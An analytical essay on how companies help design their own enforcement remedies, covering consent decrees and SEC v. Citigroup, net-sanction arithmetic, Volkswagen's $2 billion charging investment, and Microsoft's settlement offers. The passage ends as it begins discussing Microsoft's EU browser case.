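# When Violators Help Write Their Own Remedies: Settlements, Consent Orders and AI Developers

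## Why regulators let violators help design the remedy, and what can go wrong

Most enforcement cases against companies end in a settlement. A regulator or prosecutor alleges that a company broke the law, and the two sides negotiate what the company will pay and what it will change. The changes are the remedy. For example, a bank may agree to tighten its controls, or a software company may agree to offer its customers rival products. The company often proposes or drafts part of the remedy, carries it out and reports on its own progress. A regulator does not always have to approve the part the company designs. AI developers now face the same arrangement, because they write most of their own safety rules and therefore most of the fixes when those rules fail.

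Economists analyse arrangements like this as a principal-agent problem, in which an agent works on behalf of a principal but may have different interests. Here the principal is the public, together with the agency or court that acts for it. The agents are the company that broke the rules and any monitor, an outside person or firm that checks whether the company carries out its remedy. The company knows its own business better than the regulator does and pays for the remedy, so it has the means and the motive to choose one that is cheap, easy to satisfy or, in some cases, profitable.

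### The legal instruments

In the United States, an agency that wants a court to enforce its settlement uses a consent decree. It files a complaint together with an agreed judgment, which becomes a court order when a judge signs it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, described the decree in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Citigroup Global Markets, Inc* (2014) as a hybrid that courts interpret largely as a contract and enforce as an order. With an agency consent order, the agency accepts the company's agreement and issues it as its own order, without a court.

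In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file criminal charges against a company and drop them later if it meets set conditions. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

The European Commission can close a competition case with a commitment decision. The company under investigation offers changes. The Commission invites comments and then makes the changes binding, normally without deciding whether the company broke the law. The EU's AI Act has a similar procedure for the most capable general-purpose models.

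| Instrument | Who approves it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Consent decree (US) | A judge, under a lenient test | Contempt of court |
| Agency consent order (US) | The agency itself | Civil penalties, often after a new court case |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors; a US judge only allows the delay of the trial | Trial on the charges already on file |
| Non-prosecution agreement | Prosecutors alone | Criminal charges |
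| Commitment decision (EU) | The European Commission, after public comment | Fines of up to 10% of yearly turnover, or a reopened case |

American judges have sought a larger role in the criminal agreements. In 2013 John Gleeson, a federal judge in Brooklyn, reviewed the deferred prosecution agreement between the Justice Department and HSBC. According to *Lessons from SEC v. Citigroup* (Shapiro, 2014), Gleeson examined the agreement closely under a public-interest standard and then approved it, partly because it required the bank to change its management, adopt compliance mechanisms and accept a monitor. Appeals courts in Washington (2016) and New York (2017) have since ruled that trial judges have no general power to supervise such agreements. In Britain, by contrast, a judge must find that the agreement serves the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate.

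In the EU, too, the company's offer determines what the regulator reviews. In Alrosa (2010), the Court of Justice held that the Commission need not search for the least burdensome remedy itself. It has to check that the commitments address its concerns and that the company has not offered less burdensome ones that would address them equally well.

Companies promise very different things in these settlements. In *Corporate Therapeutics at the Securities and Exchange Commission*, Barnard (2008) ranks the settlement terms of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, by how intrusive they are. A 2006 case against the bank Bear Stearns is near the mild end. The SEC alleged that the bank's brokers had sent clients unauthorised emails during the quiet period around share offerings. The bank had to review its own procedures and certify that they were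 now adequate, and it paid no penalty. The telecoms company Qwest, which according to the SEC had fraudulently booked over $3.8 billion of revenue, paid $250 million and created the post of chief compliance officer. McAfee, a software company, paid $50 million and hired an independent consultant to examine its accounting controls. WorldCom, at the most intrusive end, had to accept a monitor with exceptional powers, a measure that usually accompanies criminal charges.

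### How little a judge may examine: SEC v. Citigroup

In October 2011 the SEC sued Citigroup over a billion-dollar fund built mainly on subprime mortgage securities. According to the complaint, Citigroup told investors that an independent adviser had chosen the assets, but Citigroup had influenced the choice of about $500 million of them and then bet that those assets would lose value. Citigroup made about $160 million, and the investors lost more than $700 million.

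The SEC filed the settlement with the complaint. Citigroup would pay $285 million: its $160 million profit, $30 million in interest and a $95 million penalty. It would also accept an injunction against violating the same provisions again and take certain internal measures for three years. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

Jed Rakoff, the trial judge in Manhattan, asked both sides, among other things, how often in the past decade the SEC had brought contempt proceedings against large financial firms for breaking earlier settlements. Rakoff (2011) reported in *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission v. Citigroup Global Markets Inc* that the SEC had not sought to enforce this kind of injunction against any financial institution for at least ten years. He called the penalty "pocket change" for a company of Citigroup's size, and could see little that the SEC gained apart from a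 "quick headline". He also compared the case with a settlement of the year before, in which Goldman Sachs had made $15 million and paid a penalty of $535 million. He refused to sign the Citigroup settlement mainly because, without any proven or admitted facts, he could not tell whether it was fair, reasonable, adequate or in the public interest.

Both parties appealed. Since neither wanted to defend the refusal, the appeals court appointed a lawyer to do so. In June 2014 the Second Circuit overturned Rakoff's decision and set a new test. A trial judge must ask whether a decree is fair and reasonable and, if it includes an injunction, whether it would disserve the public interest. To judge fairness, the court should at least check that the decree is lawful, that its terms are clear, that it resolves the claims in the complaint, and that it is free of collusion and corruption. The judge may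 not demand proof that the allegations are true, or reject a decree over a policy choice such as settling without an admission. The judge has to approve the decree unless the record gives a substantial basis for doubting that it meets the test.

The appeals court also removed the word "adequate" from the test. It reasoned that injured investors can usually bring their own suits, and that where they cannot, the SEC represents them and is "politically liable" if it does so badly. For self-designed remedies, this deletion is the most important part of the ruling, because whether the repair will work and whether it will cost the company anything are questions of adequacy. The court noted that the SEC could avoid even the remaining judicial review by using its own administrative remedies, although these may be weaker than a court's injunction.

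Rakoff approved the settlement under protest in August 2014. He wrote that he feared settlements would now face "no meaningful oversight whatsoever" (Rakoff, 2014, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Citigroup Global Markets Inc*). He added that he did not understand how the SEC could be politically liable, since its charter keeps it free of political interference.

Commentators have taken positions between those of the two courts. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the ruling, *SEC v. Citigroup Global Markets, Inc*, agreed that Rakoff had overreached when he asked whether the allegations were true, but argued that the appeals court had overcorrected. Its best argument is that a lenient settlement may be the only evidence of collusion, so a judge who is not allowed to consider leniency is unlikely to detect collusion. The comment proposed a deferential check in which the judge compares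 the penalty with the company's gains and the investors' losses. American judges already do something similar in antitrust cases, where the Tunney Act lets them consider whether a settlement is adequate and how it affects competition.

Shapiro would not have judges review the terms of a settlement. A judge with a crowded calendar does not know the agency's other cases or its wider strategy, and may focus on the wrong issue. In 1995, for instance, Judge Stanley Sporkin refused a decree between the Justice Department and Microsoft because it did not address "vaporware", the announcement of products that do not yet exist in order to keep customers from buying a competitor's. The government had not complained of the practice; Sporkin had read about it in a book. An appeals court reversed him within four months and took him off the case. Shapiro would instead have judges ask whether the agency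 has a conflict of interest, and whether it knew enough to weigh the settlement's costs and benefits. The second question suits self-designed remedies because most of their problems start with the agency's ignorance of the company's systems.

Judges still occasionally refuse to approve consent decrees. In February 2026, the Second Circuit upheld one such refusal in *United States Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Local 580* (2026). The government had sued an ironworkers' union for racial discrimination in 1971, and the union had been under a consent decree since 1978 and had been found in contempt several times. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, wanted a new decree that would end court supervision after three years. Its economist had found no significant racial disparity in how the union sent members to jobs. But the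 union had properly collected the data only from June 2018, despite a court order to keep them, so the economist had only about one year of records. The trial judge asked for the records from 2009 to 2018, did not get them, and refused to sign. The appeals court agreed that without reliable data nobody could tell whether the settlement resolved the original complaint. Its order sets no precedent, and it rested on a fifty-year history that few cases have. Still, the case shows how a violator can come close to benefiting from its own poor records.

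### The chain of delegation

The public wants the harm to stop and other companies to be deterred. It relies on an agency with a limited budget and other cases waiting. A quick settlement serves both the agency and the public insofar as it frees time and money for those cases. But their interests diverge because, as Shapiro notes, citing the economist Steven Shavell, both parties to a decree may rationally accept one that does society more harm than good. Officials also gain from a large headline value, the announced sum of the settlement, which newspapers report that day. Whether the remedy works becomes clear only years later, and only if someone evaluates it.

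The company wants to close the case with as little expense, management time and bad publicity as possible. Barnard interviewed eight lawyers, all anonymously, who had worked in SEC enforcement or defended companies against it. They said the SEC's staff prefer to write the first draft themselves, often by copying from earlier settlements, and the company's lawyers then negotiate to weaken it. By that time the company has usually investigated itself and made many of the corrections, so it knows more about the problem than the SEC does. Nobody openly trades money for promises, but one lawyer described companies that would gladly accept intrusive conditions if the penalty fell from, say, $150 million to $100 million. Some of the SEC's own lawyers thought of the conditions as "window dressing". Eight interviews are a small sample, drawn from people who negotiate for a living, and the practice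 may have changed since 2008.

Sporkin, who ran the SEC's enforcement division from 1974 to 1981 before becoming a judge, began the practice of placing consultants in companies as monitors. He wanted them to serve as the staff's "eyes and ears". By the time of Barnard's interviews, the company proposed a candidate, the staff questioned the candidate about independence and outlook, and disputes were rare. The company also pays the monitor, and there is experimental evidence that auditors report differently depending on who picks and pays them.

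The monitor relies on what the company's employees share, the agency relies on the monitor's report, and the public mostly learns what the agency chooses to announce. An error or omission by the employees or the monitor can therefore reach the public even if nobody lied.

### The case for letting the company design the repair

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite make the classic case for this approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which proposes "enforced self-regulation". Each company writes rules for its own circumstances, and the agency approves them or sends them back. The company's own compliance staff apply the rules day to day, and the state can punish a breach of them like a breach of any other law. They argue that rules written for one company fit it better than rules written for a whole industry, and that the company can revise them as its business changes. They also argue that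 a company's own inspectors know where to look, and that managers are more committed to rules they wrote themselves and find it harder to complain that those rules are unworkable.

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) study a related approach in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Under management-based regulation, the state orders companies to plan how they will reach a public goal and lets them choose the means. A food plant, for instance, has to work out where contamination could enter its process and how it will control each of those points. The state could instead prescribe a technology, which works well when companies are alike, or a result, which works well when the regulator can measure it easily. Where companies differ widely and results are hard to measure, planning by the company itself may be the best option left. Coglianese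 and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe the state's role here as that of a "meta-regulator", which directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee how well they do it.

These arguments are especially strong in enforcement cases, because the agency has to specify changes to a system it has never run. If it writes the details itself, it will get some of them wrong. Barnard cites the SEC's settlement with Charter Communications, a cable company accused of ignoring disconnection requests to inflate its subscriber numbers, as an example of how detailed such orders can become. The settlement fixed when Charter had to cut off customers who did not pay (60 to 75 days after the due date), when it had to write off their debts (90 to 110 days), and even whether it drew up budgets from the top down or the bottom up. Barnard worries that managers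 under such terms cannot change an arrangement that fails and do not know whom to ask for permission. She also doubts that a securities regulator knows the best way to govern companies in every industry.

Letting a violator propose its own remedy is also faster. A trial takes years, the agency may lose, and the harmful practice may continue in the meantime, whereas a company that proposes its own repair can start right away. An agency that insisted on designing every remedy itself would bring fewer cases, so some violators would face no remedy at all. Critics of self-designed remedies should compare them with that outcome, not with the ideal order a well-informed regulator would write if it had unlimited time and money.

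### The case against

Kimberly Krawiec set out the main objection in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law reduces the liability of companies that have "effective" internal compliance programmes. Courts and regulators cannot easily tell whether a programme is effective, so they look for visible features such as codes of conduct, training sessions and hotlines. A company can supply these without changing how it does business. Krawiec argued that the evidence does not show that such structures prevent much misconduct, and that the policy may both weaken deterrence and make companies spend money on structures that achieve little. She also compared the arrangement to an incomplete contract. The parties leave gaps in the rules, and the lawyers, consultants and managers who later fill them do so in their own interest.

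Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that companies would write rules that help them evade the spirit of the law, that agencies would have to read and approve a great many separate rulebooks, and that regulators who work so closely with companies might come to share their views. Coglianese and Lazer caution that under management-based regulation it is uncertain what counts as good management, and regulators need to intervene at several stages of production. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and a co-author warn against overstating what the approach can achieve, since it does not always change companies' performance much.

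Supporters and critics of self-design agree that the company knows more than the agency, but disagree about whether the agency can tell a good plan from a bad one. Letting the company write the plan is most attractive where results are hard to measure, which is also where cosmetic compliance is hardest to detect. If an agency leaves the plan to the company because it can't measure results well, it will have the same problem when it checks the company's work.

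A second difficulty is that much of the theory deals with ordinary companies, while a remedy applies to one that has already broken the rules. Ayres and Braithwaite described regulation as a pyramid, with self-regulation at the bottom and stricter, more prescriptive control further up. The regulator moves up when a company abuses its freedom. Under this scheme, a first violation through ignorance might still justify a self-designed remedy, but a repeat offender, which the SEC said Citigroup was, has a much weaker claim to one.

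### What a remedy really costs: the net sanction

A simple calculation helps to separate the announced size of a remedy from its weight. The net sanction is what the remedy costs the violator after two deductions:

net sanction = cost of the remedy − spending that would have happened anyway − revenue the remedy brings

Suppose a company settles a case by promising to spend $100 million on a programme. Before the case, it had planned to spend $30 million of this. The programme also brings in fees and new customers worth $25 million. The net sanction is 100 − 30 − 25 = $45 million, less than half the announced figure.

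The deduction for planned spending reflects what regulators call additionality, the requirement that a remedy consist of things the violator would not have done without it. Additionality is hard to check from outside because only the company knows what it had planned, and a company that expects a settlement has a reason not to write its plans down. Barnard's interviews also suggest that when a company has made most of the corrections before the talks begin, the threat of enforcement may well have caused them. Those corrections may then be additional even though the settlement adds nothing to them.

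The $30 million of planned spending gives the public nothing new, but the $25 million of revenue does not reduce the repair, because $70 million of new activity still goes ahead. A remedy can therefore repair well while punishing lightly, and an agency may reasonably accept that if its goal is repair. This is harder to defend when the revenue comes from a stronger market position, because the violator's competitors then pay for part of the punishment.

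The gap between the two figures also distorts bargaining. Suppose the agency can choose between a $60 million cash penalty and the programme just described. The company prefers the programme because it costs only $45 million. Officials who care about the headline also prefer it because they can announce it at $100 million. The sanction is then a quarter smaller than it could have been. This can happen without corruption, and the test that American judges now apply would not detect it.

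Citigroup's settlement was mostly cash, so planned spending and revenue hardly affect its value, but the headline figure is still larger than the punishment. Of the $285 million, $160 million was the profit from the transaction and $30 million was interest, which only makes up for the passage of time. The punishment was the remaining $95 million plus whatever the internal measures cost. Leaving out interest and those measures, Citigroup would pay $255 million if caught, for a transaction that earned $160 million. A company that knew these figures in advance and cared only about money would expect to gain from the transaction if it put the chance of being caught below about 63%. For Goldman Sachs, with $15 million of profit and a $535 million penalty, the corresponding figure is under 3%. The comparison leaves out tax, as well as private lawsuits and damage to reputation, which can exceed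 any official penalty. US law generally lets companies deduct the cost of restitution and of coming into compliance if the settlement identifies it as such, but not fines, which gives companies another reason to prefer a programme to a penalty.

### When it pays to perform honestly

After it has signed, a company can still cut corners in carrying out the remedy. If it weighs only money, it will perform honestly when

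chance of detection × penalty if detected > saving from cutting corners

Suppose the company can save $40 million by doing the work badly and has a 20% chance of being caught. The penalty then has to be at least $200 million to cancel the expected gain, since 20% of $200 million is $40 million. If better checks raise the chance of detection to 40%, a penalty of $100 million is enough. If the law caps the penalty at $50 million, the agency needs to detect four cases in five.

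The condition is somewhat easier to meet if a company that is caught must also go back and do the work properly. The company then keeps the $40 million only if it escapes detection, so its expected gain is $32 million and a penalty of $160 million is enough. An order to finish the work cannot replace the penalty, because a company that risks only having to do the work later loses nothing by skipping it now.

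Letting a company draft its own plan affects every term in the condition. The company can choose commitments whose quality is hard to verify, which raises the saving from doing them badly. It can describe them vaguely, so an agency that suspects a breach has trouble proving it. It may also decide which figures to report. Past enforcement also affects how likely a penalty seems. If the SEC had really not tried to enforce an injunction like Citigroup's against any financial firm in ten years, a rational bank would have put the chance of a penalty close to zero, and at that level hardly any penalty is large enough to deter a breach.

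### What formal economics adds

A violator can sometimes pass part of a remedy's cost back to its customers. Severin Borenstein's *Settling for Coupons* (1996) analyses antitrust cases in which companies accused of overcharging compensated buyers with discount coupons for future purchases. The coupons give the seller a reason to raise its price. If a seller charges $100 and half of its sales now involve a $10 coupon, it can raise the price to $105 and still receive $100 on average, because coupon holders pay $95 and everyone else pays $105. If sales hold up, the coupons cost the seller nothing, and buyers without coupons pay for the others' compensation. Competition limits how far a seller can raise its price, but the companies in these cases are accused of suppressing competition. The extra revenue from the price increase reduces the net sanction, but it will not appear in any account of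 what the settlement cost.

An agency that fears a merger will reduce competition often lets it proceed if the companies sell part of the business to someone else. Joseph Farrell discussed a problem with negotiating such remedies in 2003. The merging companies know which factories, contracts and employees a buyer would need to compete with them, while the agency mostly has to guess. The companies also benefit if the buyer is weak, so they will readily accept a package that looks complete but lacks something essential, and will resist one that would create a real competitor. The agency cannot simply choose whatever package they resist, because they will also resist one that is merely wasteful. It can treat quick agreement as a reason to look again, and consult people who do not share the companies' interest, such as customers and possible buyers.

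Michele Polo and Patrick Rey have modelled how commitment decisions affect deterrence, meaning the behaviour of companies not yet under investigation. A commitment ends a harmful practice sooner and saves the agency the cost of proving its case. But companies expect to be able to offer one. Suppose a practice earns $30 million, the chance of an investigation is 40%, and the fine would be $100 million. The expected fine is $40 million, so a company that cares only about money avoids the practice. If the company can expect to settle with a remedy whose net sanction is $45 million, the expected cost falls to $18 million and the practice becomes profitable. The agency could restore deterrence by spending the savings on more investigations, but it would have to raise the chance of one from 40% to about 67%.

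## Volkswagen: a penalty that built a charging business

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of selling nearly 500,000 diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and aggravate lung disease. Volkswagen admitted the cheating, and in June 2016 it agreed to a partial consent decree with the federal government and California. Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, approved the decree that October.

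The settlement's headline value was $14.7 billion, of which up to $10 billion was for buying back or modifying the cars and compensating their owners. Another $2.7 billion went into a trust fund that pays for cuts in pollution elsewhere. The remaining $2 billion was an investment in charging stations and other support for zero-emission vehicles, mainly battery-electric cars. Volkswagen spent this $2 billion through a subsidiary and owned what the subsidiary built, although Legal Planet's *Major Settlement Announced in Volkswagen Emissions Fraud Litigation* (2016), a post on an environmental law blog, reported that the company would pay regulators and consumers about $14.7 billion. Strictly speaking, the investment was not a penalty. Volkswagen paid its civil penalty of $1.45 billion under a separate settlement in 2017, according to EPA's *Volkswagen Clean Air Act Civil Settlement*.

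### From draft plan to credited spending

*The ZEV Investment Commitment* (2016), an appendix to the decree of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, required Volkswagen to invest $2 billion over ten years. The EPA supervised the $1.2 billion for spending outside California, and the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, supervised the $800 million for spending inside it. The appendix divided the ten years into four 30-month cycles, each with $300 million of spending outside California and $200 million inside it.

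At the start of each cycle, Volkswagen drafts a plan that lists sites, charger types, expected costs and a timetable. It discusses the draft with the regulator and submits a final version for approval. It then builds the chargers and reports its spending each April. An outside accounting firm checks the claimed costs, and the regulator decides how much to credit towards the $2 billion. Volkswagen also drafts the guidance on which costs qualify, subject to the regulators' approval.

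The EPA checks whether the national plan meets the requirements of the appendix, but Volkswagen is "solely responsible for every aspect of selecting" the investments, including their timing and location. California's board, by contrast, may reject all or part of a plan at its discretion, and Volkswagen may carry out only the parts the board has approved.

Volkswagen could not save money by building less. If it had fallen short of the national target of $600 million after two cycles, it would have had to pay the shortfall as a penalty and still invest the missing sum later. Any shortfall at the end of the ten years also becomes a penalty of the same size. But Volkswagen had a reason to spend where the stations would earn the most or help it sell the most cars, and the appendix leaves most of those choices to the company.

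### The safeguards, and what California changed

Several terms limited how far Volkswagen could favour itself. The chargers had to be able to serve all plug-in cars through connectors that no single carmaker controlled. Chargers at or next to Volkswagen dealerships did not count towards the total. Volkswagen could not buy services from its own affiliates if an outside supplier offered the same quality at a materially lower cost. It also had to spend between $25 million and $50 million per national cycle on public education about electric cars. EPA (2016) explained that this publicity could not feature, favour or advertise Volkswagen's vehicles or services.

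Volkswagen proposed three accounting firms for the audit, and the federal government chose one, which Volkswagen paid. The firm's main task was to check that the claimed costs were real and fell within the approved plan. Volkswagen's annual reports had to show how much drivers used the stations, but the credit depended on how much Volkswagen spent, regardless of use.

The negotiators also tried to ensure that Volkswagen funded projects it would not have carried out anyway (additionality). It could not claim projects that its management board had approved before the scandal broke, that the law or an earlier contract already required, or that it was carrying out jointly with other carmakers. But Volkswagen itself certified that its projects met these conditions, and the conditions did not exclude projects it would have approved a year or two later anyway.

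Volkswagen probably would have approved some spending on American chargers without the settlement. In June 2016, the month of the settlement, it announced a strategy to launch more than 30 electric models and sell two to three million electric cars a year by 2025. That November it agreed with BMW, Daimler and Ford to build about 400 fast-charging sites in Europe, which no court had ordered. A recital in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Second California Partial Consent Decree* (2017) presents the $2 billion as evidence of Volkswagen's commitment to the Californian market for electric vehicles, alongside "the introduction of new Volkswagen ZEVs". Volkswagen would surely have spent less than $2 billion on American chargers by choice, and it might have shared the cost with other carmakers as it did in Europe, but the amount would still have been well above zero.

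Public consultation gave outsiders little power over the national plan. Volkswagen had to invite suggestions from states, cities, tribes and federal agencies, but it did not have to act on them or reply. California had a stronger position and used it to change who would benefit from the stations, although Volkswagen still owned them. The board issued *Guidance to Volkswagen on First 30 Month Electric Vehicle Infrastructure Investment Plan*, and when the company submitted that plan in March 2017, the board asked for more detail. A new state law also directed the board to strive for at least 35% of the money to benefit low-income or heavily polluted communities. Volkswagen adopted that goal in a supplement, and the board approved the plan in July.

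### What Volkswagen gained

Volkswagen created a subsidiary, Electrify America, to carry out the investment. The appendix has no rule on the fees drivers pay, so the company keeps the revenue. Owning the network also helped Volkswagen sell cars. Early American buyers of its electric ID.4 received three years of free fast charging. Ford and Hyundai bought charging packages from Electrify America for their own customers, so competitors were paying Volkswagen's subsidiary to use the network it had built as a remedy.

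In June 2022 the German engineering company Siemens became Electrify America's first outside investor. Siemens and Volkswagen together invested $450 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion, including the new money. Siemens contributed a little over $100 million of that for a minority stake and a board seat. Electrify America planned to have 1,800 stations and 10,000 chargers by 2026, but in 2025 it had about 1,000 stations and 5,000 fast chargers. Drivers were using them heavily, and the company reported about 16 million charging sessions for 2024.

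Reliability was a weakness of American charging networks in general. In 2022 David Rempel and colleagues visited every public fast-charging station in the San Francisco Bay Area that was open to all brands, including Electrify America's, and tested 657 connectors. About 72.5% of them worked. Under the decree, if Volkswagen fails to carry out its approved maintenance plan, it owes $2,000 a day at first and $50,000 a day after a month. But Volkswagen wrote that plan, and the decree sets no minimum share of chargers that must work.

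Volkswagen must maintain the stations for ten years from the date of the decree, no matter when it builds them. It therefore has to maintain a station that opened in October 2025 for only about one year. The investment period also ends in October 2026 unless the regulators have granted an extension. After that, Volkswagen and its co-investor may run, shrink or sell the national charging network they own.

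The net sanction depends partly on Electrify America's revenue, but Volkswagen must report costs and usage, not income. The 2022 valuation can substitute for the missing income figures because investors value a business by the profits they expect from it. Excluding the new investment, Electrify America was worth $2 billion, equal to Volkswagen's whole commitment. On the decree's timetable, Volkswagen would have spent about $1.1 billion by then and still owed about $0.9 billion.

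How good a deal this was for Volkswagen depends on whether the investors' $2 billion valuation included the $0.9 billion that the company still had to put in. If it did, the business built so far was worth the $1.1 billion it had cost, and the net sanction was about zero. If it didn't, Volkswagen had turned $1.1 billion of compulsory spending into an asset worth $2 billion. Neither calculation deducts the spending that Volkswagen would have chosen anyway, which would lower the net sanction further.

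The valuation is weak evidence, though. Volkswagen was on both sides of the transaction, and Siemens makes charging equipment and may have had other reasons to invest. Investors became far more pessimistic about charging companies afterwards. Shares in ChargePoint, a large American charging company, lost more than 90% of their value between mid-2022 and the end of 2024. Before any deduction for planned spending, the net sanction is $1 billion if the finished network is worth $1 billion, and $1.5 billion if it is worth $500 million. Volkswagen probably lost money on the investment, but much less than $2 billion, and nobody could have known in 2016 how much it would lose.

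### The trust fund in the same decree

The $2.7 billion trust is a useful comparison because the same parties negotiated it at the same time. Volkswagen paid the money in three yearly instalments of $900 million and later added $225 million for a second group of cars. Wilmington Trust, an independent trustee, holds the money. All 50 states, Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C. take part, and a separate trust serves Native American tribes. Each state's share depends mainly on how many of the illegal cars were registered there, with a minimum of $7.5 million. California's share was the largest, at $381.3 million.

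States choose from a fixed list of projects, such as replacing old diesel trucks, school buses, tugboats and railway engines. They may spend up to 15% of their share on charging stations for passenger cars, according to *Volkswagen Settlement Funding* (2016), a guide for cities from the climate policy organisation C2ES. Volkswagen has no say in how the money is spent and owns nothing it buys, so the trust's net sanction is close to its full $2.7 billion.

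| | Charging investment | Mitigation trust |
|---|---|---|
| Announced value | $2 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Who chooses the projects | Volkswagen, with a regulator's approval | States and tribes, from a fixed list |
| Who holds the money | Volkswagen | An independent trustee |
| Who owns the results | Volkswagen's subsidiary | Mostly public bodies and local vehicle operators |
| Rough net sanction | Between zero and $1.5 billion | About $2.7 billion |

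The regulators could also calculate how large the trust needed to be, whereas no comparable calculation supports the $2 billion. The EPA expected the trust to offset all the excess nitrogen oxides that the cars would emit over their lifetimes. Volkswagen had to add $85 million to it for every percentage point the company fell short of its national target of getting 85% of the cars fixed or off the road.

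The trust's structure would have suited a charging network less well, because more than 50 governments with separate budgets would have had trouble building a consistent network along interstate highways. One company could plan the whole network, but it did not have to be Volkswagen. A trustee could have held the $2 billion and invited charging companies to bid for it. The public would have received similar stations, and Volkswagen would have paid the $2 billion without gaining a charging business.

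### Objections and replies

Charging companies, including ChargePoint, warned that the decree would distort their market. A competitor that has to spend $2 billion whether or not it earns a return can take the best sites and undercut companies that must repay their investors. Groups that supported the investment shared some of this concern. The Sierra Club's *Appendix C of Volkswagen Settlement Consent Decree* (2017), a joint letter to the head of Volkswagen's American business, welcomed the money but asked him to structure the investment to foster competition. The Pace Energy and Climate Center's *Comments on Volkswagen* also asked for competitive markets and customer choice.

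The charging market survived. ChargePoint and its rival EVgo both went public in 2021, and charger makers gained a large customer. But this does not settle the argument, because nobody knows how many stations other operators would have built at the sites Electrify America took.

Consumers Union (2016), the advocacy arm of the magazine *Consumer Reports*, supported the $2 billion investment but asked for tighter terms. It wanted the decree to exclude any investment for which Volkswagen received a public subsidy, since the company would otherwise be "double dipping". In the net-sanction model, a subsidy has the same effect as revenue. If Volkswagen received a $10 million grant towards a $50 million group of stations, its cost would fall to $40 million, while the credit could remain at $50 million. Consumers Union also wanted to cap public outreach at 5% of the investment so that more of the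 money would produce something tangible. The national plan's minimum for outreach, $25 million out of every $300 million, is already more than 8%.

The government received nearly 1,200 comments on the decree in 30 days. The U.S. Department of Justice replied in its *United States Motion for Entry of Partial Consent Decree* (2016) that people could debate the details of any such plan, and that the regulators had struck a reasonable balance. The department agreed to several changes to the trust but none to the charging investment.

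The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, and nine allied groups wanted the court to strike out the national investment. They argued that it had no nexus, or connection, with the violation, because if the trust already offset all the excess pollution, the chargers had no environmental harm left to repair. The U.S. Department of Justice answered that the trust dealt with the excess pollution, while the investment dealt with a broader injury to buyers who had wanted an environmentally friendly car and had unknowingly bought a dirty one. Yeatman (2016), in *Executive Lawmaking in EPA-Justice Department-Volkswagen Settlement*, objected that the Clean Air Act does not regulate false advertising.

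The think tank has the stronger argument. Other parts of the settlement compensated the deceived buyers and offset the pollution. The fraud may also have slowed the market for clean vehicles, since some of those buyers might otherwise have chosen an electric car, but the government did not estimate that loss when it defended the investment. Without an estimate, we cannot tell whether $2 billion was too much or too little.

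The Competitive Enterprise Institute also called the investment an "agreement to agree". The EPA's guidelines for environmental projects in settlements rule out promises to spend a certain sum on a project that the parties will define later, and the public had to comment on Appendix C before Volkswagen had drafted a plan. Leaving the details open made sense because charging technology was changing quickly, and a ten-year list of sites and equipment written in 2016 would soon have been out of date. But it also meant that Volkswagen made most of the important choices after the court had approved the decree.

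The think tank's constitutional objection concerned Congress's control of public spending. In 2011 the Obama administration asked Congress for $300 million for electric vehicle infrastructure and did not get it. The decree secured four times as much for the same purpose. Yeatman warned that any president could copy the method by stepping up enforcement and settling with companies that agreed to fund the president's priorities. In December 2016 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the programme, *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Settlement* (2016). The subcommittee's chairman, Tim Murphy, opened the hearing by referring to "significant questions" about the programme.

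One possible reply is that the money never belonged to the government, and that Volkswagen, not the EPA, chose the national investments. But giving Volkswagen more freedom strengthens the charging companies' complaint. If the EPA had picked the sites to protect competition, it would have looked more like an agency spending money that Congress had refused to provide. An independent trustee would have eased the competition problem but would not have satisfied critics who thought only Congress should fund chargers.

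Breyer could do little to resolve any of this. The U.S. Department of Justice reminded him that a judge may approve or reject a proposed decree but may not modify it before entering it. To remove the charging investment, he would have had to reject the whole decree, including the buybacks that would take polluting cars off the road.

### Microsoft's offer to schools

Fourteen years earlier, another federal judge had refused a remedy that would have helped Microsoft expand. Consumers had accused the company in more than 100 lawsuits of using its monopoly to overcharge for Windows. In November 2001 Microsoft proposed to settle most of them by giving software, reconditioned computers, training and some cash to more than 12,500 of the country's poorest schools over five years. The announced value was over $1 billion, but much of that was software valued at far more than the cost of making another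 copy.

Apple objected because schools were one of the few markets where it still competed strongly with Microsoft. Its chief executive, Steve Jobs, suggested that Microsoft instead give the $1 billion in cash to an independent foundation. In January 2002 J. Frederick Motz, the Baltimore judge handling the cases, rejected the settlement. He found that the foundation meant to run the programme would be underfunded. He was also concerned that the donations would flood part of the school market with Microsoft's products and harm competition there.

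The case against Microsoft's offer was considerably stronger than the case against Volkswagen's chargers. Much of the problem was that the net sanction was small. The software would have cost Microsoft little, and students and teachers who learned to use it might have become paying customers. Volkswagen's chargers were expensive to build, and drivers of other brands could use them. Microsoft's remedy also threatened to repeat the harm for which consumers were suing it, whereas Volkswagen had broken pollution rules and had no dominant position in charging.

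The two judges also had different jobs. In a class action, private lawyers settle on behalf of consumers who are mostly absent, and the judge must make sure the terms are adequate for them. Breyer was reviewing a decree that public agencies had negotiated, and courts presume that such agencies represent the public.

Microsoft settled with California consumers in 2003 for up to $1.1 billion in vouchers, which they could spend on any manufacturer's computers and software. Two-thirds of the unclaimed amount went to the state's poorer schools.

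## Microsoft and Google: choice screens designed by the companies they were meant to restrain

Eight years after making American schools an offer that would have spread its own products, Microsoft offered to show its European customers other companies' products. Windows ran on about 90% of the world's personal computers and came with Microsoft's own browser, Internet Explorer. Opera, a Norwegian browser company, complained to the European Commission in December 2007 that this kept other browsers from competing on their merits. In January 2009 the Commission told Microsoft of its preliminary view that tying the browser to Windows was illegal.

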